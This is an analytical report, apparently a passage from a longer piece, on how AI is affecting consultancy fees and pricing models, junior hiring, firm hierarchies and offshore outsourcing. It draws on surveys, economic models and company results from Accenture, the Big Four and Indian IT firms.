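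KPMG, as a client, has made the same demand of its own auditor, Grant Thornton. It argued that AI makes audits faster and cheaper, and threatened to find another auditor if the fee didn't reflect this. Grant Thornton replied that good audits rely on expert human judgement and that its fees also had to cover technology. Consultancies tell their clients much the same thing. The fee fell by 14 per cent, to $357,000. Law firms, which also bill by the hour, are getting similar requests. One partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that questions about AI savings come up in almost every pitch.

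Some Australian companies now write a 10 per cent discount into contracts where consultancies use AI to work faster with fewer people, according to an article on the website of Revium, a small advisory firm. In the example above, a 10 per cent discount would leave the consultancy earning slightly less than it did before AI, and the client would pay far more than under hourly billing. Both sides could reasonably feel they had given up too much. In Australia, PwC has responded by pointing to the cost of AI tools and training and by promoting "value-based" billing.

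Large companies expect bigger discounts than this. *Stop buying AI like labor*, HFS Research's survey of 304 large companies, found that they expected to pay an average of 19 per cent less for services delivered mainly by AI. That discount would reduce the margin in the example by about a sixth. The survey also describes a North American bank that received a proposal at the previous year's rates, although the supplier stated in its slides that AI would do the modelling overnight. The bank sent the proposal back, and two weeks later the supplier returned with a different price for the same work.

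The survey is less reliable on how much clients would actually pay. It asked how they would like to share the gains on a project that had apparently cost about $200,000. Some 85 per cent liked the idea of paying roughly $50,000, in proportion to the work that remained, and 76 per cent liked paying more than $200,000 if AI brought faster delivery or new capabilities. At least 61 per cent must therefore have liked both ideas. Another reason for caution is that HFS Research produced the survey with EY, which sells these services.

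Maroulis (2026), in *The US Consulting Market in 2026*, reports that half of 200 senior American buyers expected to pay higher fees this year despite the savings from AI, which is some evidence against a general fall in fees. But the buyers may have meant higher hourly rates, and projects could still become cheaper if hours fall faster than rates rise.

### What official price figures show

Official statistics don't yet show AI making consulting cheaper. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows that management consulting prices rose by 3.4 per cent between December 2025 and April 2026. Most of the increase came in January, when many firms set new rates.

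A wider index from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which includes technical consulting, fell by 9.3 per cent in August and stayed at that level in September. The bureau's *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows that prices for logistics consulting alone fell by 22 per cent in August, which may account for much of the drop. AI should lower prices gradually and in many kinds of consulting, so a sudden fall in one speciality probably has another cause.

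These indexes could also miss the savings. If they mostly follow hourly rates, a project that takes half the hours at a slightly higher rate will show up as a price increase, even though the client pays much less.

An older study suggests that savings can take a long time to reach clients. Ribes (2020), in *What is the impact of labor displacement on management consulting services?*, modelled what happens when consultancies move work to cheaper locations. In the model, based on figures from consulting for the German transport industry, prices fell by an average of 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, prices would take about 42 years to fall by the 19 per cent that large companies expect. AI will probably lower prices faster, because the savings are larger and clients have read about them, but consultancies are unlikely to pass on all the savings unless clients ask.

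### Nothing has replaced the hourly rate

Consultancy leaders increasingly accept that hours are a bad basis for fees, but they have not agreed on a better one. Krishnan Chandrasekhar, who leads PwC's American tax business, says "time's becoming less and less of relevance" when the firm discusses prices with clients, but PwC is still exploring how to charge for value instead. Its American chief executive, Paul Griggs, says the firm will turn some tax and consulting services into AI tools that clients pay for by subscription or use. HFS Research concludes that AI has broken the link between hours and value, and that nothing has replaced it.

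Clients also struggle to move away from time-based contracts. In the HFS survey, 73 per cent of companies had used them over the previous two years, but only 39 per cent were comfortable with them when AI does much of the work. By contrast, 39 per cent had used outcome-based fees and 72 per cent were comfortable with them. One reason may be that buyers can compare two consultancies' daily rates much more easily than their promises to improve customer loyalty.

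Estimates of how common outcome-based fees are vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Forrester's *Which Technology Service Providers Are Strategic To The Enterprise?* found that more than half of 2,078 buyers of services use them. A company with one such contract among fifty would presumably count. HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort* found that only 5 per cent of companies that outsource customer service paid mainly for outcomes under their main contract, although 76 per cent were open to it. Customer service should be one of the easier services to charge for by outcome, since call centres already measure nearly everything.

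Share of revenue is a better guide to how much consultancies depend on fees tied to results. McKinsey's share of about a quarter seems unusually high. TSIA's *The State of Professional Services 2026* reports that value-based and outcome-based fees still bring in only a small share of professional services revenue.

### Why outcome-based fees are hard to write

Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, explain the difficulty with a standard economic model of contracts. A client cannot see how much useful effort a consultant makes, so it has to pay for something it can see, such as hours or results. Neither is a perfect guide. A consultant can bill for many hours without achieving much, and a client's sales can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the consultant. In the model, the best contract depends more heavily on the more reliable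 of the two:

weight on results ÷ weight on hours = noise in hours ÷ noise in results

Noise means variance, a statistical measure of how far hours or results tend to stray from the effort they are supposed to reflect.

Results are noisy for two reasons. The client may not know exactly how much its costs fell, or whether they fell because of the consultant, a new manager or cheaper fuel.

Suppose the noise in hours is 4 and the noise in results is also 4 (1 from measurement and 3 from attribution). The client should then give hours and results equal weight. Once the consultancy starts using AI internally, the client can no longer tell whether a report took two hours of thought or two hours plus a lot of computing, so hours become a worse guide to effort. If the noise in hours rises to 12, results should get 75 per cent of the weight.

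Next, the consultancy installs an AI agent in the client's business that records its own results exactly. Measurement noise falls to zero, but the weight on results rises only to 80 per cent because the attribution noise of 3 remains. Better measurement can make it easy to pay for each fraud an AI agent catches. It helps much less with paying for strategy advice by results, because nobody can tell how the client would have done without the advice.

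The model also implies that less of the fee should vary when both hours and results are noisy. A consultancy that could lose money because of a recession will charge extra for taking that risk, and the client gets little in return if the bonus mostly rewards luck. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos therefore expect many consultancies to end up with contracts that combine a fixed payment with a smaller one for results. They expect this arrangement to last wherever results remain hard to attribute.

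An experiment can sometimes solve the attribution problem. A retailer with 200 shops could install a consultancy's pricing system in 100 of them, chosen at random, and pay the consultancy a share of the difference in profit between the two groups. A company cannot do the same with a merger, because it would have no unmerged group to compare with.

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as success. Salesforce, a business software company, charges for one of its AI agents only when the agent resolves a customer's problem without human help. Even with an outcome this clear, the contract has to specify whether a customer who gives up counts as a resolved case. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos warn that people who know a measure affects their pay may focus on improving the measure instead of the underlying result. Consultancies also face a risk when the result depends on the client, who could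 ignore good advice and then refuse to pay because nothing improved.

This account is persuasive but theoretical. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos say that real contracts make their predictions plausible but do not prove them. They held background discussions with three Accenture executives, and their Stanford lab has received a gift from the firm. Accenture did not commission or review the work.

Their model explains little about who keeps the savings. A better contract increases the total gain, which the client and the consultancy then divide by bargaining. KPMG could get a lower audit fee because it could credibly threaten to change auditors. A consultancy's client has similar bargaining power if several firms are bidding or if an in-house team could do the job. Clients should therefore receive more of the savings as more consultancies learn to use the same AI, since rivals could undercut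 a firm that kept the whole saving.

### Would cheaper projects mean more work?

Lower prices need not mean less work for consultants, because clients may buy more. Suppose AI makes half the work on a typical project five times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 times as much labour as before. If everyone's time costs the same and the price falls as much as the labour, the project becomes 40 per cent cheaper.

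What happens next depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* is the elasticity, and it stays the same however far the price falls, then:

projects sold = 0.6^(−*e*)

total labour = 0.6 × projects sold = 0.6^(1 − *e*)

The last two columns of the table assume that juniors used to do the half that AI speeds up. Figures are rounded.

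| Elasticity | Projects sold | Total labour | Junior labour | Senior labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.29 | 0.22 | 1.08 |

If elasticity is above 1, consultants as a group have more work than before. But even in the bottom row, juniors lose more than half of their work, while seniors' work more than doubles. For juniors to keep all their hours, clients would have to buy five times as many projects after a 40 per cent price cut, which would require an elasticity of about 3.1. A consultancy could therefore have more work overall and still have little reason to recruit graduates.

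The optimistic result also depends on consultancies passing the savings on to clients. If they keep half, the price falls by only 20 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, clients then buy 40 per cent more projects, and total labour falls to 0.84 of its original level instead of rising to 1.29. If consultancies keep all the savings, the price stays the same, clients buy no more projects, and labour falls to 0.6.

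Several of the model's assumptions are too favourable to consultants. Juniors cost clients less than partners, so speeding up junior work reduces the bill by less than it reduces the hours. In the earlier fee example, halving the junior hours cut total hours by 38 per cent but the bill at hourly rates by only 31 per cent, so demand would need an elasticity of about 1.3 to restore the lost hours. Clients also spend their own employees' time on a project. If that costs as much as the consultancy's fee, a 40 per cent lower fee makes the whole project only 20 per cent cheaper. The model also assumes that clients with more work will hire consultants to do it, but many could use the same AI themselves.

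There is little direct evidence on which row of the table is closest to the truth, and elasticity probably differs a lot between services. Demand for software rewrites may be quite elastic, because GitHub would not have attempted its rewrite at the old cost. Many small companies might also buy advice for the first time if it became much cheaper. But a company that replaces its payroll system every fifteen years won't replace it every seven because installation costs less, and companies don't merge because merger advice is cheap.

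Capgemini's history gives some support to the optimists. Aiman Ezzat estimates that the firm's labour per project has fallen by at least two thirds in 20 years, compared with 40 per cent in the model. The industry still grew, but clients also had more new technology to install, so the growth is weak evidence of how much more work clients buy when prices fall.

Recent British spending looks less encouraging. City AM's *UK firms slash consulting spend amid rising AI adoption* reports that median spending on consulting was 1.9 per cent lower in August than a year earlier, although companies' total spending rose 2.2 per cent. Over the same year, the share of businesses paying AI companies rose from one in thirteen to one in seven. If AI had made consulting cheaper, a fall in spending would suggest an elasticity of demand below 1. But the figures don't separate prices from the number of projects.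 They also don't show that the businesses buying AI were the ones spending less on consultants.

### Government contracts

Cuts by public buyers are even harder to connect with AI. In February 2025 the US General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for federal agencies, picked out ten firms with consulting contracts worth billions of dollars and told agencies to itemise and justify the work. Source Global Research reports that agencies cancelled some projects and paused and later restarted others. Some of the firms laid off staff.

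The review was part of the Trump administration's campaign to shrink the federal government, which explains the cuts better than AI does. AI agents were far weaker in early 2025 than they are now, and an agency that restarted a project after a few weeks had evidently not found software to replace it. The cuts also aren't evidence of how clients respond to prices, because the agencies were under orders to spend less whatever the consultants charged.

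Source Global Research suggested at the time that the review might reduce demand elsewhere less than people expected. Public-sector consulting is mostly a national business, and governments outside the United States spend about $75 billion a year on professional services.

The demand for itemised bills may affect who keeps the savings from AI more than the cancellations did. An agency that can see it is paying for 1,600 hours of junior analysis can more easily ask why AI isn't doing half of that work.

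## What has happened to revenue, hiring and structure at consultancies

Most consultancies are not shrinking, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing consultants on a large scale. Accenture is the easiest to examine because it is publicly traded and must publish regular accounts. Its revenue and workforce both grew in the year to August 2026, though at one point its shares had lost more than half their value.

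### Accenture's job cuts in 2025

In September 2025 Accenture announced a six-month "business optimization program". According to its *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), it had already recorded a charge of $615 million and expected about $250 million more. The charges covered severance pay and the disposal of two businesses Accenture had bought. The second charge came to $308 million (StockStory, 2025), bringing the total to about $923 million, or 1.3 per cent of a year's revenue.

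Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said the firm was dismissing people it did not think it could retrain in the skills it needed. She expected the programme to save more than $1 billion, which the firm would reinvest, according to Fortune (2025). She also expected headcount to rise over the following year, and it did.

Sweet attributed these cuts to clients wanting different skills. Accenture had 40,000 AI and data specialists in fiscal 2023, 77,000 in September 2025 and more than 85,000 by March 2026. Clients may no longer want some consultants' skills because AI now does that work, but Accenture did not separate those cuts from the rest, so the cuts alone don't show that AI replaced consultants.

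Dismissals matter less than recruitment, because a consultancy can shrink by recruiting less, and few outsiders will notice. Webull reports that 14 per cent of Accenture's staff left voluntarily in fiscal 2025, which is about 109,000 people. If the same share left in fiscal 2026, Accenture had to bring in roughly 144,000 people to end the year with 814,000. If it had brought in a third fewer, its workforce would have shrunk by 13,000 without any dismissals.

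### Revenue per employee

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $69.7 billion | $74.2 billion | Up 6.5% in dollars, 5% in local currency |
| Staff at year end | 779,000 | 814,000 | Up 4.5% |
| Revenue per employee | $89,500 | $91,200 | Up 1.9% in dollars |
| New contracts signed | $80.6 billion | Over $84 billion | Up 5% in dollars, 3% in local currency |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15.6% | 15.8% | Up 0.2 points |

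In local currency, which excludes changes in exchange rates, revenue per employee rose by only about 0.5 per cent, or 2.4 per cent if one divides revenue by the average number of staff during the year.

*Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that Sweet credited AI with raising Accenture's revenue per employee. AI may well have helped, but the gain is small enough to have other explanations. AlphaSense counts 17 acquisitions by Accenture during the year. One of them, the network-testing company Ookla, earned $231 million in 2025 with 430 employees, or about $537,000 each. Buying companies like that raises the average even if Accenture's existing employees are no more productive.

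Accenture's revenue per employee would have roughly doubled if AI had halved the labour in a typical project and prices had held. It did not, so either AI has reduced labour on only a small part of the firm's work, or clients have received most of the benefit. The nearly flat margin fits both explanations. AlphaSense reports that prices were stable over the full year but fell in many parts of the business in the last quarter.

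Accenture is still recruiting juniors. In its *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), Sweet said it would hire more entry-level staff in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, which she called "important for our financial model". That makes sense for a firm that profits from having many juniors for each senior employee. In October she said Accenture would keep hiring in every market in fiscal 2027, including at entry level, but would hire fewer people than in 2026.

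Accenture forecasts growth of 3 to 6 per cent in local currency for fiscal 2027, and expects acquisitions to contribute 2 to 2.5 points of that. Its existing business might therefore grow by between 0.5 and 4 per cent. Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) reports that the company expects growth to speed up from fiscal 2029. That target is three years away, so it deserves less weight than the forecast for the coming year.

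### The March 2026 reorganisation

Accenture used to organise its staff by type of service. In September 2025 it put them all in a single unit, arguing that this would make its work faster and simpler to sell, since nearly 80 per cent of its large deals combined several services. In March 2026 it divided that unit into seven groups, according to a Japanese blog post by a former Accenture consultant (Takuma, 2026). Most of the groups match a part of the client's business, such as finance, supply chains or personnel. A client's finance director can now buy advice, installation and the running of the system from one group.

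Accenture is also training what it calls "reinvention deployed engineers". It distinguishes them from "forward-deployed engineers", who it says get a client to use AI, whereas its own engineers are responsible for making the client's business more valuable. It intends to charge for their work by results. Takuma is unconvinced that this is new, writing that Accenture's consultants have always worked on clients' premises and put technology to use there.

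In June 2026 Accenture agreed a five-year partnership with an IT subsidiary of the electricity company TEPCO. Accenture's staff work inside the subsidiary, and the target is more than ¥10 billion of cumulative value, partly from lower costs. If the fee depends on that target, Accenture has a reason to use as few people as it can. But the two companies will have to agree on which savings came from the partnership.

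### Why the share price halved and then jumped

By late June 2026, Accenture's shares had fallen by more than 57 per cent in a year and Capgemini's by nearly 40 per cent, according to *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%* (Holloway, 2026). On 1 October, Accenture's shares rose by more than 17 per cent, to about $214. The first three prices in the table are the average prices Accenture paid to buy back its own shares.

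| Period | Share price | Adjusted earnings per share | Price ÷ earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | $295 | $12.93 (fiscal 2025) | 23 |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | $246 | $12.93 (fiscal 2025) | 19 |
| June to August 2026 | $132 | $13.97 (fiscal 2026) | 9 |
| 1 October 2026 | $214 | $13.97 (fiscal 2026) | 15 |

Earnings rose by 8 per cent while the price more than halved, so investors had changed their minds about the future. A simple formula gives an idea of how much:

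share price = annual earnings per share ÷ (return investors want − growth they expect)

Suppose investors want a return of 9 per cent a year and Accenture pays out all its earnings. A share price of $295 then implies that they expected earnings to grow by 4.6 per cent a year for ever, while $132 implies a decline of 1.6 per cent a year and $214 implies growth of 2.5 per cent. The exact rates depend on the assumed 9 per cent return, but the summer price of $132 makes sense only if investors expected Accenture to shrink slowly.

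Investors had some reason to worry besides AI. *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) reports that new contracts in the quarter to May were weaker than analysts expected, especially for managed services, and that Accenture narrowed its growth forecast. Conflict in the Middle East was also hurting its business there. Capgemini's shares fell along with Accenture's, which is good evidence that investors feared for consultancies. But revenue was still growing, so the falls do little to show that clients were replacing them.

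Accenture's share price rose in October after the company reported quarterly revenue of $18.68 billion, above the $18.04 billion analysts had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026). The price had already recovered to around $183 by then. Part of that recovery apparently came in September, when Anthropic chose Accenture to help assess the safety of its AI development. One good quarter makes an imminent collapse unlikely, but it doesn't show what clients will want in 2030, which is around when the head of Deloitte's Japanese business expects the consulting market to peak.

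### McKinsey, BCG, Bain and the Big Four

The large strategy firms and the Big Four are private partnerships or networks of them, so they publish much less than Accenture. The table's figures come from the firms' own announcements and, for McKinsey, press reports. Most are for 2025, before the strongest AI agents were available. The Big Four's totals include audit and tax.

| Firm | Revenue | Staff |
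|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | $15–16 billion a year, roughly flat for five years to 2025 | About 40,000 in mid-2025, down from 45,000 at the end of 2023 |
| BCG | $13.5 billion in 2024, up 10% | About 33,000 in 2024 |
| Bain | Does not publish it | About 19,000 in 2025 |
| Deloitte | $70.5 billion, year to May 2025 | About 470,000 |
| PwC | $56.9 billion, year to June 2025 | About 364,000, down from 370,000 |
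| EY | $53.2 billion, year to June 2025 | About 406,000, up from 393,000 |
| KPMG | $39.8 billion, year to September 2025 | About 276,000 |

McKinsey and BCG sell similar advice and have had access to the same AI models, but BCG was growing by 10 per cent a year while McKinsey did not grow and lost a tenth of its staff. AI can't be the main reason for the difference. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that McKinsey was considering further cuts of around 10 per cent in departments that do not serve clients, or a few thousand jobs over two years. AI may have more to do with these cuts, because those departments do a lot of routine office work.

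Graduate recruitment has fallen more clearly. In Britain, KPMG took on 942 graduates in 2024, down from 1,399 a year earlier, and the other three large accountancy firms made smaller reductions. PwC's British firm recruited about 1,300 school leavers and graduates in 2025, down from 1,500. An internal PwC presentation that Business Insider published in August 2025 showed plans to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by 32 per cent over three years, from 3,242 to 2,197, with AI and the use of cheaper staff abroad listed as reasons. PwC has also dropped a 2021 plan to add 100,000 people worldwide in five years, and its global chairman, Mohamed Kande, cited AI when explaining why.

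Other firms are recruiting more. Eric Kutcher, McKinsey's North America chair, said in 2025 that the firm planned to hire about 12 per cent more people in the region in 2026. IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Capgemini has increased its graduate hiring tenfold, according to Lorica's interview with Ted Levine, though an increase that large probably started from a low base.

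Several firms are changing the kinds of people they employ as well as the size of their workforce. In Japan, KPMG aims to double its AI consultants to 800 by 2029, partly by retraining people whose work AI has taken over. PwC's Japanese consulting business expects its workforce to grow by 5 to 10 per cent in fiscal 2027, but Accenture's president in Japan says the firm will no longer insist on adding staff. Takuma also reports that McKinsey has created a senior rank, "distinguished partner", for more than 20 consultants with deep expertise.

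### What else could explain the cuts

Consultancies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when clients were spending a lot on online sales and remote working. Accenture's workforce grew by 42 per cent, from about 506,000 in August 2020 to 721,000 in August 2022, according to its annual reports. In March 2023 it announced that it would cut 19,000 jobs. ChatGPT was then less than four months old, so it is very unlikely that AI had already taken over the work.

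Generative AI probably wasn't the main reason KPMG took on fewer graduates in 2024. GPT-4 was the best AI model for most of 2023, and BCG consultants who used it were less likely to solve a business case correctly. Higher interest rates had also made clients more cautious, and fewer employees were leaving because other employers were hiring less too. A consultancy that expects fewer people to leave needs fewer recruits, even if it has the same amount of work.

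Government cuts account for another part of the slowdown. In the quarter to August 2025, Accenture's revenue grew by 4.5 per cent in local currency, and would have grown by 6 per cent without its American federal business. In the Americas, revenue grew by 5 per cent, or 8 per cent excluding the federal business. The effect was still visible in early 2026, but Accenture expects federal work to contribute to its growth in fiscal 2027, which suggests that AI has not destroyed this demand.

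AI therefore explains little of what happened before 2025. It has probably mattered more in decisions since then, because the agents have become much better and executives such as Kande now mention AI when they explain hiring plans. These explanations are imperfect evidence, because using AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people.

### What theory predicts for the pyramid

The economist Luis Garicano published a model in 2000 that explains why companies have pyramids at all. Teaching every employee to solve every problem would be wasteful, since many problems are rare. It is cheaper for juniors to learn how to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert. If a junior can solve a share *z* of problems, and helping with one takes an expert *h* times as long as the junior spends on it, the number of juniors that one expert can support is:

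juniors per expert = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

Suppose each junior works on ten problems a week and solves 80 per cent of them, and an expert spends half as long on each problem passed up (*h* = 0.5). One expert can then support 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 juniors. The ten juniors work on 100 problems a week and pass 20 to the expert, who has time for exactly 20. Consultancies call this ratio of juniors to experts leverage.

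Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of hierarchy. In their model, AI that can work by itself but has little knowledge takes over routine work and pushes people towards the expert's role. If it has extensive knowledge, it becomes the expert, and more people do routine work with its help. AI that works by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, who have the most to gain from advice.

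Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add that AI makes convincing mistakes, so somebody who understands the work has to check it. They distinguish automation, where AI does a task itself, from augmentation, where it helps a person do more. A consultancy can use either at the junior or the expert level.

| Use of AI | Example in a consultancy | Predicted effect on juniors |
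|---|---|---|
| Automating junior work | AI builds the cost model and a junior checks it | The firm hires fewer juniors, who need to know more |
| Augmenting junior work | A junior builds the model with AI's help | The firm can hire juniors who know less |
| Automating expert work | AI answers juniors' questions before they go to a partner | The firm can hire juniors who know less |
| Augmenting expert work | AI helps partners answer questions faster | The firm can hire juniors who know less |

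They also predict that leverage will fall at first and rise later. The earlier example shows why this could happen with automation. Suppose AI answers the 50 easiest problems and one junior can check all its answers. Five juniors work on the other 50, so the firm needs six juniors instead of ten. The expert still receives the same 20 hard problems, so leverage falls from ten to six. Later the firm hires juniors who know more and pass on only ten problems. Those take half an expert's time, so leverage rises to twelve. But the firm still needs only six juniors for the 100 problems, so a recovery in leverage would not bring back the lost junior jobs.

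Xu and colleagues also argue that recent falls in junior employment reflect companies' choice to automate, not an inevitable effect of AI. Their model makes this plausible but cannot rule out other causes. Companies are also less free to choose than this argument implies. A consultancy may not be able to keep ten juniors if a rival delivers the same cost model with six, and automation becomes cheaper relative to augmentation as agents make fewer mistakes.

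### What studies of junior hiring found

In a 2025 study of ADP payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues compared workers of different ages in jobs that AI affects more and less. After 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most affected occupations fell by about 13 per cent relative to the less affected ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or rose. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, as Xu and colleagues' model predicts.

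The study's main strength is that it compares workers within the same company, which removes the effect of a company cutting jobs of every kind because business is bad. The comparison does not remove the effect of a shock specific to one kind of junior job, such as a slump in software recruitment after the 2021 boom.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared companies rather than occupations, using online career profiles and job advertisements covering some 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as using AI if it advertised for people to install it. Within six quarters, junior employment at these companies fell by 9 to 10 per cent relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. Most of the fall came from hiring fewer people rather than from dismissals, a less visible method that is also open to Accenture. However, companies that advertise for AI specialists are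 unusual and may have had other plans to reorganise.

Neither study could show whether the content of jobs was changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) examines this question using 9.4 million American job advertisements, sampled from the 188 million posted between January 2021 and June 2025. The researchers used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and judge which ones AI could greatly speed up. They measured a job's exposure to AI as the share of such tasks.

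Average exposure can fall because companies advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they rewrite the jobs. Suppose half of a consultancy's advertisements are for analysts, with 60 per cent exposure, and half are for client managers, with 20 per cent. The average is 40 per cent. A year later, analysts are 40 per cent of advertisements and their exposure is down to 50 per cent, so the average is 32 per cent. Of the eight-point fall:

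- hiring fewer analysts accounts for four points (0.1 × 60 − 0.1 × 20)
- rewriting the analyst's job accounts for five points (0.5 × 10)
- one point has to come off, because the rewriting applies to fewer analysts (0.1 × 10).

From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in which jobs companies advertised accounted for 52 per cent of the fall in exposure, and rewritten jobs accounted for 39 per cent. The interaction between the two accounted for the rest. For senior jobs, 71 per cent of the fall came from changes in which jobs companies advertised. Junior jobs changed in both ways, which fits Accenture's statement that it still wants entry-level staff but is changing what they do.

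Wang and colleagues measure what companies asked for, and their method does not show that AI caused the change. They also cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who argue that wider economic forces may explain the fall in entry-level hiring. That argument is strongest for the months just after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies were using it much. It less easily explains why senior workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

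Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI had reduced junior hiring in exposed jobs by 2025, perhaps by around a tenth. They do not examine consultancies separately. Most of their data also predate agents that can do a consultant's task from start to finish, so the effect may be larger now.

### Where future partners would come from

If AI does the work that used to train juniors, consultancies may struggle to find people who know enough to catch the AI's mistakes. The head of KPMG's Japanese consulting business accepts that juniors may find it harder to gain experience. Takuma, who used to work with him, thinks a junior who relies on AI can perform well on a project without learning to think it through.

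A smaller intake need not cause an immediate shortage of managers. Suppose a consultancy recruits 1,000 graduates a year and 15 per cent of those remaining leave each year. After six years, 377 are left to become managers. If it recruits only 700 and the same share leaves each year, 264 are left. But it could still have 377 if it reduced the share leaving to just under 10 per cent. Consultancies that follow "up or out" have some room to keep more of their juniors, though this would make them less selective and leave fewer former consultants for clients to hire.

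Consultancies may need fewer managers in six years. If AI improves as much in that time as it has in the last three years, a firm that trains enough people for today's projects might end up with too many. But firms can't plan their partnerships on that assumption with much confidence, and training takes years to restart once it stops.

The larger difficulty is who pays for juniors to learn. When firms charged for time, clients paid for it without noticing. In the earlier fee example, a junior who cost $70 an hour brought in $300, even while slowly learning to build a spreadsheet. If AI builds the spreadsheet, an hour of practice costs the firm $70 and brings in nothing. At 400 hours a year, that is $28,000 per junior, less than a tenth of the margin each full-time junior used to produce. Most large firms could afford it. But a rival could spend nothing on training and hire away the managers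 other firms had trained by offering higher salaries. If enough firms did that, few would train anyone.

Fixed fees may make it a little easier for consultancies to train junior staff. AlphaSense reports that more than 65 per cent of Accenture's new contracts now have fixed fees, counting those that pay by results. A client that pays by the hour can refuse to be charged for a trainee who is only watching, but under a fixed fee the consultancy can bring the trainee and bear the cost itself.

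## What has happened to offshore IT and back-office outsourcing

The largest offshore outsourcing suppliers, which publish their staff numbers every quarter, were growing slowly in autumn 2026, and most were still adding staff. If AI is replacing outside firms, offshore outsourcing should be among the first businesses to shrink, because much of the work is routine and clients renegotiate their contracts every few years. AI seems to be reducing what the suppliers earn from older kinds of work, but nobody has measured the fall well.

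### How the business works

An offshore outsourcer makes money from the difference in wages between two countries. Suppose a European insurer employs 200 clerks to process claims, at €45,000 a year each. An outsourcer offers to do the work in India for €18,000 per clerk and pays €9,000 of that in wages and office costs. The insurer's bill falls from €9 million to €3.6 million, and the outsourcer has €1.8 million left for management, sales and profit.

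Clients expect a supplier to get better at a job with practice, so contracts often promise them a lower price each year. If this contract runs for five years and the price falls by 5 per cent a year, the outsourcer receives €2.9 million in the last year. If its costs per clerk rise by 6 per cent a year, each clerk costs about €11,400 by then. To still keep half of its revenue, the outsourcer has to process the same claims with 129 clerks instead of 200.

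Falling prices and shrinking teams were normal before generative AI, and outsourcers grew by winning new work faster than their old contracts shrank. AI could make that much harder. An insurer that thinks software can handle half its claims may demand a 30 per cent discount to renew its contract. If contracts worth a fifth of an outsourcer's revenue come up for renewal each year and every client gets that discount, the outsourcer loses 6 per cent of its revenue a year, not counting new work.

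### Results for the quarter to September 2026

The table covers five of the largest firms, with growth rates in constant currency to exclude exchange-rate changes. Infosys's revenue rose by 10.7 per cent in rupees over the year but by only 1.5 per cent in constant currency (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%*). The rest of the increase came from a weaker rupee. Most of the other figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and Cognizant's from Business Standard's *Cognizant trims 2026 revenue growth guidance again amid macro uncertainty* (2026).

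| Firm | Revenue, on the previous quarter | Revenue, on a year earlier | Change in staff over the quarter | New contracts | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | Up 0.5% | Up 1.5% to 6%, depending on the region | Up 4,258, to 598,056 | $9.6 billion | $3.1 billion a year, about 10% of revenue |
| Infosys | Up 1.2% | Up 1.5% | Up 4,480, to 332,542 | $5.2 billion, large contracts only | 10.5% of revenue |
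| HCLTech | Up 2.3% | Up 2.6% | Up 6,450 | $3.3 billion | $219 million in the quarter, about 6% of revenue |
| Wipro | Flat | Up 0.6% | Down 6,716 | $2.6 billion | No comparable figure |
| Cognizant | – | Up 4.8% | Up 3,200, to 359,900 | Down 7% on a year earlier | No comparable figure |

Together the five firms added about 11,700 people. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy, a partner at the advisory firm Catalincs, warns in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that this isn't a sign of recovering demand, because graduates usually start work in this half of the year. Year-on-year comparisons avoid this seasonal effect. TCS had about 1 per cent more staff than in September 2025, Infosys about the same number and Cognizant about 3 per cent more.

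These firms also still recruit many juniors. All but 314 of the people HCLTech added were new graduates, and Infosys plans to hire about 20,000 graduates this financial year. KPMG and PwC, by contrast, have cut graduate recruitment. The difference may be that Indian graduates cost much less, so using AI instead saves less.

Over half of Cognizant's software development now uses AI, according to *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026). Yet its revenue per employee grew by only about 2 per cent over the year. As at Accenture, either AI has saved little labour overall or clients have received most of the benefit. In April Cognizant announced Project Leap, an AI-led restructuring that would cost up to $320 million and involve job cuts in several regions, according to *Cognizant to spend up to $320 million on AI-led restructuring, workforce impacted* (Das, 2026). Its workforce still grew in the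 September quarter.

Wipro is the exception. Its revenue was flat, and its headcount fell by 6,716 in a quarter when outsourcers usually grow. These figures would fit either a firm replacing staff with AI or one cutting costs because it had stopped growing.

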